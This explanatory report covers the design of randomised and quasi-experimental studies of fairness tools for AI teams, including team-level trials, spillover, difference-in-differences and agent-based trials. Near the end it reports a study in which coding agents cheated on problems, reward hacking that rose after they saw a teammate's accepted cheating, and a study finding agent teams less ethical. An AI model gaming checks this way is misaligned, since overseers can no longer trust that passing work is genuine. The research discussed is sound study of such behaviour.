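At ρ = 0.2, using teams of 32 instead of teams of eight triples the number of people but reduces the number of teams needed by only five per arm. The trial needs at least 13 teams per arm however large they are, because a team never provides more information than 1/ρ = 5 independent people would. If the teams differ in size, Hemming and Taljaard suggest recruiting 25% more of them, which means 25 per arm if they average eight people.

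We can only guess the value of ρ for AI teams. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values in education between 0 and 0.20, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as typical for training delivered by site. *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients' satisfaction with care*, the protocol for a workplace trial, assumes 0.037. A value of 0.2 is cautious by these standards, but developers who edit the same code may resemble each other more than students in a class do. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, trials don't report many of the figures that later researchers need to calculate sample sizes, so even a small trial on AI teams would be useful if it published its ρ.

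The analysis also has to account for the grouping of developers into teams. Treating developers as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of √2.4, or about 1.5, and would produce a statistically significant effect about 21% of the time, instead of 5%, for a tool that has none. The simplest correct method is to calculate one average per team and compare the averages.

That method gives every team equal weight, which may not be what the company wants. Suppose that half of the teams have four members and half have 20, and that a checklist adds three fairness checks per developer in the small teams and none in the large ones. The average effect is 1.5 checks per developer if every team counts equally, but 0.5 if every developer counts equally. Researchers should decide before the trial which average they are estimating.

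Randomising individuals can still be the better choice for a tool that one person can use alone, even if some of its benefit reaches colleagues. Suppose developers in the control group get a fifth of the benefit through their teammates. The measured difference between the arms would then be 80% of the true effect, and the trial would need 64 / 0.8² = 100 people per arm, still well below the 154 needed when randomising teams. The estimate would be a fifth too small, but Hemming and Taljaard consider this kind of error less dangerous than the biases of cluster trials because its direction is predictable.

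### One model per team

If each team builds one model and the outcome is a property of that model, such as the gap in true positive rates between men and women, the sample size is the number of teams. A trial with 20 teams of eight in each arm has 160 developers per arm but 20 models. To detect a difference between arms of half a standard deviation in that gap, it would need 64 teams per arm.

With 20 models per arm, the trial has 80% power only for an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations. In the bank's example, where the standard deviation of the gap across teams is 5.4 points, that is nearly five points. The toolkit would have to remove most of the average seven-point gap for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the effect. A trial that is large enough to show a change in how developers work may therefore be far too small to show whether their models are any fairer.

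A trial needs fewer teams if it measures each one more than once. If every team builds four models and the correlation between models by the same team is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The trial then needs 64 × 2.5 = 160 models per arm, which takes 40 teams instead of 64.

Adjusting for a measurement from before the trial is often cheaper. It multiplies the number of teams needed by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between teams' results before and after the trial starts. With *r* = 0.7, the trial needs 33 teams instead of 64. The bank may already have the data it needs, because it can calculate the gap for each team's previous model from old records.

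### When there are only a few teams

Many companies have fewer than ten comparable AI teams. The usual formulas for standard errors and p-values assume many independent units and become unreliable with so few. According to *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals*, earlier research suggests that the resulting bias is probably minimal with 14 or more clusters per arm but present with seven.

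An exact test, also called a permutation test, avoids the problem. Researchers assume that the tool did nothing, so every team would have had the same result in either arm. They then list every way the lottery could have assigned the teams. The p-value is the share of those assignments that would have produced a difference at least as large as the one they observed.

With three teams in each arm, there are 20 possible ways to assign the teams. Even if all three toolkit teams do better than all three control teams, a two-sided randomisation test also counts the assignment with the arms swapped, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20 = 0.1. With four teams in each arm, there are 70 possible assignments and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

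| Design | Possible outcomes of the lottery | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams against three | 20 | 0.10 |
| Four teams against four | 70 | 0.03 |
| Four matched pairs | 16 | 0.13 |
| Five matched pairs | 32 | 0.06 |
| Six matched pairs | 64 | 0.03 |

With four teams per arm, a randomisation test can give p < 0.05 only if every team in one arm does better than every team in the other. Suppose the toolkit teams audit 9, 8, 7 and 5 of their last ten models and the control teams audit 6, 4, 3 and 2. The averages differ by 3.5 audits, but one control team did better than one toolkit team. Four of the 70 ways to split the eight teams into two arms give a difference at least this large in one direction or the other, so p = 4/70 = 0.057. A trial this small also has little power, since an ordinary *t* test with four teams per arm has 80% power only if the toolkit shifts the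 team averages by about 2.4 standard deviations.

Researchers can also match teams in pairs, for example by size and by the gap in their previous model, and toss a coin within each pair. This guarantees that the two arms start out similar, but it leaves fewer possible ways to assign the teams. Eight teams in four pairs can't give a result significant at the 5% level, although the same eight teams could if they were unpaired. *School-Based Sexual and Reproductive Health Services for Prevention of Adolescent Pregnancy* therefore gives the minimum as four clusters per arm without matching, or six matched pairs. If one team in a pair dissolves, the pair also stops contributing to the comparison. Hemming and Taljaard report that matching may be less useful than it seems.

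A compromise is to list every possible assignment, discard those that leave the arms badly unbalanced, and draw one of the rest at random. With eight teams, the researchers need to keep at least 40 of the 70 assignments to be able to reach a p-value of 0.05. They also need to run the exact test over only the assignments they kept.

### Seventeen textile firms

The best-known trial of changes in how companies work had only 17 firms. In *Does Management Matter* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave Indian textile firms free management consulting and measured what happened in their factories. Their trial dealt with most of the problems a trial on AI teams would have.

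In a 2011 working paper, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues describe how they approached 66 firms near Mumbai that wove cotton cloth. Seventeen firms, which owned 28 plants, agreed to take part. The researchers had enough staff to study 20 of the plants closely. They randomly assigned 14 to treatment and six to control, and kept all the study plants from any one firm in the same group.

Consultants spent a month in each of the 20 plants diagnosing its problems and recommending changes. They then spent four more months in the treatment plants, helping managers carry out the recommendations. Including later visits to collect data, treatment plants received an average of 733 hours of consulting and control plants 225. The diagnosis gave the researchers comparable data from both groups. Some light advice afterwards gave the control firms a reason to keep cooperating, and none dropped out. The researchers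 didn't tell the firms that there were treatment and control groups.

The measure of practice was a list of 38 yes-or-no items, such as whether a plant recorded defects by type or labelled its yarn stocks. Before the trial, 93% of the treatment plants recorded defects but only 29% looked at the records every day. An AI company could likewise file fairness reports that nobody reads, and a similar list would detect this if it had separate items for filing reports and reading them.

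Use of the 38 practices rose by 38 percentage points in the treatment plants, from 26% to 63%, and by 12 points in the control plants. Average use did not change in more than 100 other plants in the area, so the diagnosis probably caused most of the control plants' increase. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding four months of help to a diagnosis, about 26 points, rather than the effect of consulting compared with nothing.

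The list was also over-aligned with the intervention, because the consultants chose the 38 practices and then taught them. The results for the cloth therefore matter more. The working paper estimates that the extra help cut an index of fabric defects by 32%. The published article reports that productivity rose by 17% in the first year, but the working paper had put the gain at 11%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

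The researchers obtained precise results from so few firms partly because they had about 100 weeks of data for each plant, much of it from machine logs. They also used an exact test, recalculating the effect for each of the 12,376 ways to choose 11 treatment firms out of 17. For defects, the p-value was 0.017. One weakness is that the consultants collected the data on their own success. A member of the research team therefore visited the firms about every two months to check the figures with the directors.

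### Spillover between teams

The researchers did not study eight of the plants closely. Five of these belonged to treatment firms and received no consulting, but their use of the 38 practices rose by 17.5 points because the owners copied what had worked in their other plants.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) revisited the plants in 2017 for *Do Management Interventions Last*. By then the treatment plants used 46% of the practices, their sister plants 47% and the control plants 32%. Had the researchers used the sister plants as the control group, they would have concluded that the consulting had no lasting effect on practices. Practices spread much less between firms than within them, and no control firm reported learning from a treatment firm.

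Spillover can happen in more ways at an AI company than among a group of weaving plants. A toolkit team at the bank might add a fairness check to a testing script that every lending team runs. The engineers who maintain a shared platform might build a chart of error rates for the toolkit teams and switch it on for everyone. A manager who oversees one team in each arm will probably ask both the same questions, and developers who change teams take their habits with them. Teams may also share a file of standing instructions for their AI coding agents, so one new line changes how all the teams work.

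Suppose that the toolkit raises the share of releases that treated teams audit by 10 percentage points, and that the control teams, by copying, improve by 4. The trial reports

10 − 4 = 6 points

It would also need (10/6)² ≈ 2.8 times as many teams to detect the smaller difference.

Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If the bank's only fairness specialist spends the year helping the toolkit teams, the control teams' audit scores may fall. A 2-point fall would raise the measured effect from 10 points to 12. The bank could not reproduce that gain by giving the toolkit to everyone, because the specialist would have less time for each team.

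The most direct way to limit contamination is to randomise larger units that have little contact, such as offices in different cities, separate divisions or whole companies. The Indian trial did this by keeping treatment and control plants in different firms. But a bank with 40 teams in eight divisions would then have eight units to randomise instead of 40. Hemming and Taljaard recommend randomising at the lowest level that keeps contamination tolerable. The bank's records of who edits which code would help it find that level.

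Researchers can also set aside a buffer, a group of teams left out of the comparison because they share code or staff with both arms. They should choose the buffer before the lottery. If they wait and then drop every control team that has worked closely with a toolkit team, they will mostly remove well-connected teams from the control arm while keeping similar teams in the toolkit arm, so the two arms will no longer be alike.

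### Giving divisions different shares

Researchers can measure spillover, rather than try to prevent it, by using two-stage randomisation, also called a randomised saturation design. Raji and Liu describe it as the typical approach when participants affect one another. Researchers first randomly assign each division the share of its teams that will get the tool, then randomly choose which teams get it. The table shows invented results.

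| Share of the division's teams with the toolkit | Releases audited by teams without it | Releases audited by teams with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – |
| A quarter | 42% | 49% |
| Half | 44% | 50% |
| All | – | 53% |

In the divisions where half of the teams have the toolkit, treated teams score 50 − 44 = 6 points higher than untreated teams, as in the ordinary trial. That difference leaves out spillover, which has raised the untreated teams by 44 − 40 = 4 points compared with the divisions without the toolkit. The treated teams are therefore 50 − 40 = 10 points higher than they would be if nobody had the toolkit. If the bank gave it to every team, audits would rise by 53 − 40 = 13 points, because treated teams also learn from each other.

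The method assumes that nothing spills over between divisions. The version that Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026) analyse in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* also assumes that only the number of treated teams in a division matters, not which ones. The second assumption is doubtful in a software company. A treated team that maintains the division's shared testing code could affect every other team by using the toolkit, while a team with a small isolated product would affect none. It would be safer to keep the team with the shared code out of the second lottery and give it the same assignment in every division.

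Suppose researchers want an exact test of whether untreated teams do better in divisions where half of the teams have the toolkit than in divisions where a quarter do. They can't simply rerun both lotteries on paper, because some untreated teams would get the toolkit in the rerun, and a hypothesis about spillover does not imply how those teams would have performed with it. Liu and colleagues instead compare only untreated teams and reshuffle only the divisions' labels.

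The number of divisions then limits the test, as the number of teams did before. Their worked example compares two groups at one level with two at another. These can be reshuffled in only six ways, so even a one-sided p-value can't fall below 1/6. A two-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least four divisions at each level. Few companies have that many, so a two-stage trial would probably have to include several companies.

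The design can also lose precision if there turns out to be no spillover, and *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) analyses how much. *Causal clustering* (2023) shows that mixing treated and untreated people within a group increases the bias in an estimate of what would happen if everyone were treated. A bank that only wants to know whether to introduce the toolkit everywhere should therefore give it to all of the teams in some divisions and to none in others.

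### Teams that change during the trial

AI teams reorganise, and people join them after randomisation. Hemming and Taljaard regard bias in who joins as a more serious threat than contamination, because it can push the result in either direction. Developers who care about fairness might ask to move to a team with the toolkit. The toolkit teams would then build fairer models partly because they had drawn careful people from the control teams, and that part of their advantage would disappear if every team had the toolkit.

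Researchers can limit this problem by listing each team's members before the lottery and, for outcomes measured for each person, following everyone on that list even if they leave the team. It would also help if whoever assigns new staff did not know which teams had the toolkit, though this is hard to arrange in an office.

Some teams will dissolve during the trial. One treatment firm in the Indian trial was closing by 2017 because its owner had died, which was unrelated to the consulting. On an AI team, the tool itself may be the cause, for example if an audit convinces managers to abandon a project and break up the team. Suppose that each arm starts with 20 teams. All the control teams survive, and ten audit their next release. Four toolkit teams dissolve, and 12 of the remaining 16 audit theirs. Among surviving teams, the audit rate is 75% in the toolkit arm and 50% in the control arm.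 If none of the dissolved teams would have audited a release, the toolkit arm's rate would be 12/20 = 60%, and if all of them would have, it would be 16/20 = 80%. The effect could therefore be between 10 and 30 points.

Products are often easier to follow than teams, because a lending model usually outlives the team that built it. If a toolkit team merges with a control team, the researchers can keep counting each model in the arm the lottery assigned it to. This keeps the comparison fair, but it will shrink the measured effect if the merged team uses the toolkit on all its models.

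A team can also lose what it learned even if it keeps the same name. Between 2011 and 2017, the Indian plants in the treatment group dropped about 17% of the practices on the list, and Bloom and colleagues attribute well over half of those losses to a new plant manager arriving. A trial on AI teams should record changes of team leader in both arms, because a team may stop using a tool when the one person who was enthusiastic about it leaves.

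The tool may also change during the trial. Suppose the toolkit's first version adds two audits per ten releases, and an update halfway through the year raises this to five. The average effect over the trial would be 3.5, which is not the effect of either version. The researchers could freeze the software during the trial, which gives a clear answer about a version that may be obsolete by publication. They could instead define the intervention as the toolkit with whatever updates its makers release, which is closer to what a company would adopt.

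A before-and-after comparison would not isolate the update's effect. If the makers can control who receives the update, the researchers could give it to a random half of the toolkit teams first. With 20 toolkit teams, that would leave ten on each version, enough to detect only a very large difference.

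## Comparison groups without randomisation

A law, a public audit or a company-wide policy usually reaches every team it covers at once, so researchers cannot randomise which teams receive it. They can still use teams it did not reach, perhaps in another country or company, as a control group. But because the teams were not assigned at random, the two groups may differ in ways that affect the result.

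The choice of method depends on how many comparison groups there are. If there are none, Wilder and Zhou suggest an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend and compares the results with it. They imagine an organisation whose results were already improving when it introduced an algorithm. Its average result was better afterwards than before, but worse than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued, so the algorithm had probably done harm. With one comparison group, researchers can use a difference-in-differences analysis, and with several they can use a synthetic control.

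### Difference-in-differences

Suppose country A starts requiring banks to audit their lending models for bias, while country B does not. Researchers measure the average gap in true positive rates between men and women at banks in both countries. The figures are invented.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (new law) | 12 points | 7 points | −5 |
| Country B (no law) | 6 points | 4 points | −2 |
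| Difference, A minus B | 6 points | 3 points | −3 |

A before-and-after comparison in country A would credit the law with a five-point improvement, although country B improved by two points without one. Comparing the countries only after the law would make it look harmful, because A's gap is still three points larger. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (7 − 12) − (4 − 6) = −3 points

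Researchers usually get the same number from a regression, which also gives a margin of error:

gap = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if country A) + β₂ × (1 if after the law) + β₃ × (1 if country A and after the law) + error

Country B's starting gap (β₀) is 6, and the difference between the countries at the start (β₁) is also 6. The change in country B (β₂) is −2, and the effect of the law (β₃) is −3.

The two countries don't have to start at the same level. They do have to share a trend, meaning that without the law the gap would have changed by the same amount in both:

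average change in Y(0) in country A = average change in Y(0) in country B

This is the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can test it directly, because nobody can observe Y(0) for country A after the law.

The assumption also depends on the scale. Country B's gap fell by two points, which was a third of its initial size. If country A's gap would also have shrunk by a third without the law, it would have reached 8 points, and the law's effect would be one point instead of three. Researchers can't tell from the four averages which assumption is right, so they should choose the scale, and justify it, before they see the results.

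### Checking the trends

Researchers usually check for parallel trends by looking at earlier years. If the gap fell by one point in both countries in the year before the law, parallel trends are easier to believe. If it fell by three points in country A and one in country B, A was already improving two points a year faster, and the law may have contributed only one of the three points.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) measures how researchers' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub changed after Meta released its language model LLaMA. It compares about 6,400 researchers who worked on language models with about 4,800 others. A check showed that the two groups' activity was already diverging before the release, which weakens the results, and the paper makes no strong causal claims.

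Similar trends before a law don't guarantee similar trends after it. Country A's banks might get a better coding assistant in the month the law takes effect, or its newspapers might report a lending scandal. Researchers can look for the effects of such events by measuring a placebo outcome, one that the law should not affect. If the law covers only lending models, they could also measure the banks' fraud-detection models. An equally large improvement in those models would suggest that something other than the law was responsible, unless the banks had extended their new audits to them.

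Timing and spillover can also make the law look less effective than it is. If banks start auditing when parliament passes the law, a year before it takes effect, the "before" figure will already include part of the benefit. If a bank uses the same lending model in both countries, any improvement in A will also appear in B.

A comparison of two countries has only two independent units, even if it covers 500 banks, so the usual standard errors understate the uncertainty.

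### Synthetic controls and cut-offs

If several countries have no such law, researchers can combine them into a synthetic control, a weighted average that matches country A's history. Suppose that country C had a gap of 14 points before the law and 10 after it. A quarter of B plus three-quarters of C matches A's starting gap:

0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 14 = 12 points

After the law, the same mixture gives 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.5 points. Country A's gap is 7 points, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 1.5 points, half the estimate from country B alone. Many mixtures can match a single year, so researchers need to match a long series of earlier results. To judge whether chance could explain the effect, they repeat the calculation for each of the other countries as if that country had passed the law. With 20 countries in total, A would show the largest improvement by chance about one time in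 20.

A cut-off design suits a rule that applies only above a threshold. If the audit duty covers banks with at least 250 employees, those with 255 should resemble those with 245, and researchers can attribute a sudden difference in outcomes at 250 to the law. They can infer little about very large banks from this estimate, and the design fails if banks stay below 250 employees to escape the duty.

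The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training data, but they have until August 2027 to do so for models already on the market before 2 August 2025. Researchers could compare models released shortly before and shortly after the August 2025 cut-off, though there are few of them and companies choose their own release dates. So far, the summaries have been counted without a comparison group. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it found 39 summaries, and judges that another 20 models should have had one. It graded 38 of the summaries, mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. A study that only counted summaries would therefore overstate how much the public had learned as a result of the law.

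### Three companies named in an audit

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) is the best-known study of a public audit's effect on AI companies. It followed up *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in May 2017, sent the companies the results that December and named them publicly in February 2018.

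In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products on the same photographs, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows the share of faces each product misclassified.

| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
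| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5% | 0.0% |

Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the study lacks the comparison group's baseline, one of the four numbers that difference-in-differences needs. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't tell how much these two companies had improved. They still conclude that the audit reduced disparities much more in the products it targeted than in the others, which they can't establish without knowing how much the others improved.

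The missing number matters, but it can't be just anything. For darker-skinned women, the named companies' average error fell from 30.0% to 7.5%, or by 22.5 points. The unnamed companies averaged 26.9% in 2018. If *B* was their average in 2017, then

reduction due to the audit = 22.5 − (*B* − 26.9) = 49.4 − *B*

If the unnamed companies hadn't improved at all, the audit's effect would be the full 22.5 points. If their error rate for darker-skinned women had been 40% in 2017, the effect would be 9.4 points. For the effect to be zero, that rate would have to have been 49%, about the same as random guessing. That is hard to believe of commercial software, so some effect seems likely, provided that the two groups would have improved by the same amount without the audit.

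That is a large proviso with only five companies. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit, and Amazon because police were using its software. Kairos may therefore have started to improve its product because of the first audit, which would make that audit's effect look smaller. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the results, so it may have begun the work beforehand.

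There is other evidence that the audit had an influence. All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they did. The larger gains for darker-skinned women are weaker evidence. The products already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so any general improvement would have helped darker-skinned women most.

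It also mattered that the researchers ran the tests themselves. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. The improvement was also limited to one task. A later US government study of 189 face recognition algorithms tested a different one, telling whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

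### Model cards for 42 models

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), a study of model cards, did measure both groups beforehand. It covered 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 43% of the models had a card, and these accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. This does not show that cards attract users, because the developers of popular models have more reason to write one.

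To test the effect of detailed cards, the researchers added them to 42 popular models that had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote the cards, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

For the control group, the researchers drew 92 models at random from those that met the same conditions: among the 5,000 most downloaded, created in 2021 or 2022, and with little or no documentation. This made the control models similar in age and popularity to the models that got a card. But although the control group was sampled at random, the paper does not describe random assignment of the cards, so the 42 models that got one may have differed from the rest, for instance by being easier to document.

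Liang and colleagues divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, and so assumed parallel trends in percentage terms. They then ran the four-term regression described above. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), significantly more than in the control group. In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2% with new cards and 2.4% without.

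The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models went through it too. If we treat the control group's change in the second batch as zero, an average weighted by the number of models gives an increase of about 11%. Weighting by precision gives about 1%, because the first batch's estimate has a much narrower margin of error. The abstract's description of a moderate correlation between cards and downloads therefore rests on 16 models.

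Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a model card works, because a good card should deter people whose purpose the model doesn't suit. If a hospital reads that a model is unsuitable for diagnosis and chooses another, the card has worked even though the model has lost a download. Better outcome measures would be how often people use a model for something its card advises against, or how often they pick the right model for a given task.

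Someone else also wrote the model cards for the developers, so the study tests whether documentation changes what users do, but not whether a documentation template changes how a team works. The effect on users is only one link in the theory of change for such a template. Liang and colleagues call for larger, randomised studies. Hugging Face could run one by offering help with documentation to a random half of the developers whose models have no card.

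### Laws, bans and mandates

Researchers have started to study AI rules with comparison groups, but they have not yet shown whether a rule makes developers check their models more carefully or build fairer ones.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 is perhaps the neatest comparison. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares open-source developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, where activity had followed similar trends before the ban. Because the ban began and ended abruptly, the study can estimate the effects of losing and regaining ChatGPT and check one against the other. However, taking a tool away from developers differs from requiring them to audit models, which adds to their work and which they can do slowly or only on paper.

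*How to Disclose?* (2026) examines a 2023 rule by the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that requires creators to disclose their use of AI. Projects that disclosed AI use did significantly worse afterwards than similar projects. The study measures backers' reactions, not how creators worked, but such losses would give creators a reason to use less AI or to hide their use of it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) links US state rules on AI-generated content to less AI-generated content in candidates' material. The study excludes about 45% of candidates because it could not measure their use of AI, and the candidates use AI systems rather than develop them.

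Two studies of European rules look at whether products reach the market. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 language model releases by four American companies up to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Comparing the same model across markets removes differences between models, but the researchers had to judge the reason for each delay from public sources. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) compares approvals, patents and investment for AI medical devices before and after the EU announced the Act. It found no sustained significant change in most of the data, but an announcement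 is a weaker intervention than a legal duty. Neither study measured the quality of developers' work.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants to publish yearly bias audits. Researchers could compare employers there with employers in Boston or Chicago, but a finding of no effect might show only that few New York employers had complied. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called the law's enforcement "ineffective", and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

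The group under study also changes, since some employers stopped using the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Their departure could improve the average without improving any tool, just as cancelled releases can in a trial. Wilder and Zhou ask researchers to report such changes in who is in the sample. A supplier that fixes its software for New York will probably sell the same version in Boston, so the comparison would also miss the law's most useful effect.

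The published audits are also an unreliable outcome measure. The city's guidance lets auditors pool data from several employers and jobs, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* warns that the pooled figures can differ from those for a particular job. For example, a tool that favours men for one job and women for another could look balanced in the pooled data.

A company-wide mandate raises a similar difficulty because it applies to every team. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told all its developers to use AI. They started in different months, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting, and subtracted the change among developers whose AI use did not change in those months. Early adopters had already been submitting nearly two standard deviations more code than other developers, so simply comparing users with non-users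 would have given a badly wrong estimate. The researchers state that they estimate the effect of adopting AI, not of the mandate.

A bank that made a fairness toolkit compulsory could use the same method, but it would have to ask why each team started using the toolkit when it did. If teams started just as they began a wider effort to improve their models, the bank would wrongly attribute the effects of the whole effort to the toolkit.

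### Whether trials suit AI development at all

One reasonable argument against running trials on AI teams is that a trial may take two years to plan, run and publish. By then, the tools have changed and AI agents do much of the work that developers did at the start. METR's finding that AI slowed down experienced programmers was out of date within about a year.

Context may also matter more than the tool. Berman and colleagues cite Chang and Custis, who found that a company's structure and incentives can obstruct the use of documentation templates. They also cite Metcalf and colleagues, who found that companies can use impact assessments to their own advantage. If a template helps in a company that rewards good documentation and fails in one that doesn't, the average effect doesn't describe what happened in either company. On this view, researchers should study the conditions in which teams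 use a tool well, instead of asking whether it works, by spending time with teams and interviewing the people involved.

Such studies are valuable, but they can't say what would have happened without the tool, and a claim about conditions needs that information too. Suppose researchers count how many of their last ten models teams audited, with these invented results:

| Team's manager | Without the toolkit | With the toolkit | Effect |
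|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about fairness | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Is indifferent to it | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The toolkit helps three times as much under an indifferent manager as under a committed one, because teams with committed managers were already auditing most of their models. An observer who visits only the toolkit teams sees 8 audits under committed managers and 5 under indifferent ones, and wrongly concludes that the toolkit needs a committed manager. A company that acted on this conclusion would give the toolkit to the teams it helps least.

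The objection that tools keep changing also applies to observational studies, because an account of how teams used last year's toolkit goes out of date too. Researchers can test something more durable, such as a rule that teams must compare error rates before release, whatever software they use. Hospitals and schools also differ widely and keep changing, and researchers run trials in both, although Berman and colleagues call medicine and education imperfect models for the AI field.

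The objection is strongest for a tool that is still being developed. At that stage, Wilder and Zhou recommend a pilot, a small trial to find out whether a system is practical and what obstacles it faces. They say researchers should not draw conclusions about effectiveness from a pilot, because its strength is that its designers can change the plan as they go.

For a more settled tool, it works better to combine the two approaches by randomising the teams and observing how a sample of them work. Observing them is especially useful if the trial finds no effect. If logs show that few teams opened the toolkit, the company has a problem with adoption. If most teams ran it and found gaps but had no time to fix them, a later deadline might help, but better software would not.

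A combined study can also test ideas about context, if the researchers write them down before they see the results. But if half of the managers are committed and half are indifferent, detecting a difference between the toolkit's effects in the two groups takes four times as many teams as detecting an average effect of the same size. Managers' attitudes also aren't assigned at random, so the difference might be due to something else, such as committed managers having more experienced staff. Interviews can help to distinguish these explanations.

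## Trials in which AI agents do the development work

In this report, AI agents are language models that work through a task in steps, reading files, running code and fixing errors. They now write much of the code at AI companies and can train models, so an agent may receive a fairness checklist before a person does. Researchers can randomise agents as they would developers, which avoids several practical problems of trials on people, but it is less clear what the results show about human teams.

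### Cheap runs and identical starts

A researcher can start 230 runs of an agent from the same files, instructions and model version, even if they could never recruit 230 lending teams. The researcher doesn't have to persuade agents to join the control group, and agents don't hold back tasks as METR's developers did.

Researchers can run an agent from the same starting point once with the tool and once without it, which they can't do with a human team. The two runs also differ by chance, so researchers need to repeat each and compare averages. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that a model's answers can vary even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

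An AI agent also starts each new run with no memory of the treatment, whereas a human developer would remember it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) showed some coding agents that a teammate had cheated on a problem and that the system had accepted the work. When the same conversation moved on to a new problem, 70% of these agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. Control runs should therefore start in a new conversation, preferably without notes from treated runs.

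Providers update models without notice, so researchers should alternate treated and control runs. They should also keep the two arms' instructions identical apart from the tool. In one of Vaid's comparisons, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions included a sentence explaining when the system accepts work, compared with 4 of 68 when the sentence was left out.

AI agents are cheap to run, so a trial can produce more work than people have time to grade. Researchers therefore often use another language model as the grader. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared their AI grader's scores with blinded human ratings of 74 business proposals. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated proposals by teams of agents 0.34 lower on ethics than proposals by single agents. The AI grader's scores gave a difference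 of 0.43, so it got the direction right but probably exaggerated the size.

### A skin cancer model and four instructions

In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) tested whether telling an agent to be fair leads to a fairer model. They asked two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, to build a classifier that distinguishes malignant from benign skin lesions, using more than 17,000 training images labelled by skin tone. They renamed and shuffled the columns so that the agents could not rely on memorised solutions.

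In each run, the agent received one of four instructions, written as if by a dermatologist. Each instruction after the first repeated the previous one and added something more specific. The researchers ran each agent 28 times, seven times per instruction, and then read the code to see whether the agent had tried to improve fairness between skin tones.

| Instruction | What it added | AIDE pipelines with a fairness step for skin tone, out of 7 | MLZero pipelines with one, out of 7 |
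|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing about fairness | 0 | 0 |
| Hint | "Be fair towards skin tone" | 0 | 0 |
| Metric | A request to minimise the performance gap between light and dark skin without making the model worse overall | 3 | 0 |
| Methods | A list of possible techniques, such as giving some groups more weight in training | 7 | 2 |

With the hint alone, AIDE's code did not read the skin-tone column, and MLZero reweighted the data by diagnosis, not skin tone. With the metric instruction, two of its pipelines reported performance by group but did nothing to improve it. Instructions that named techniques clearly changed what AIDE did (7 of 7 versus 0 of 7; Fisher exact test, p < 0.001). The result for the three pipelines under the metric instruction could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.19).

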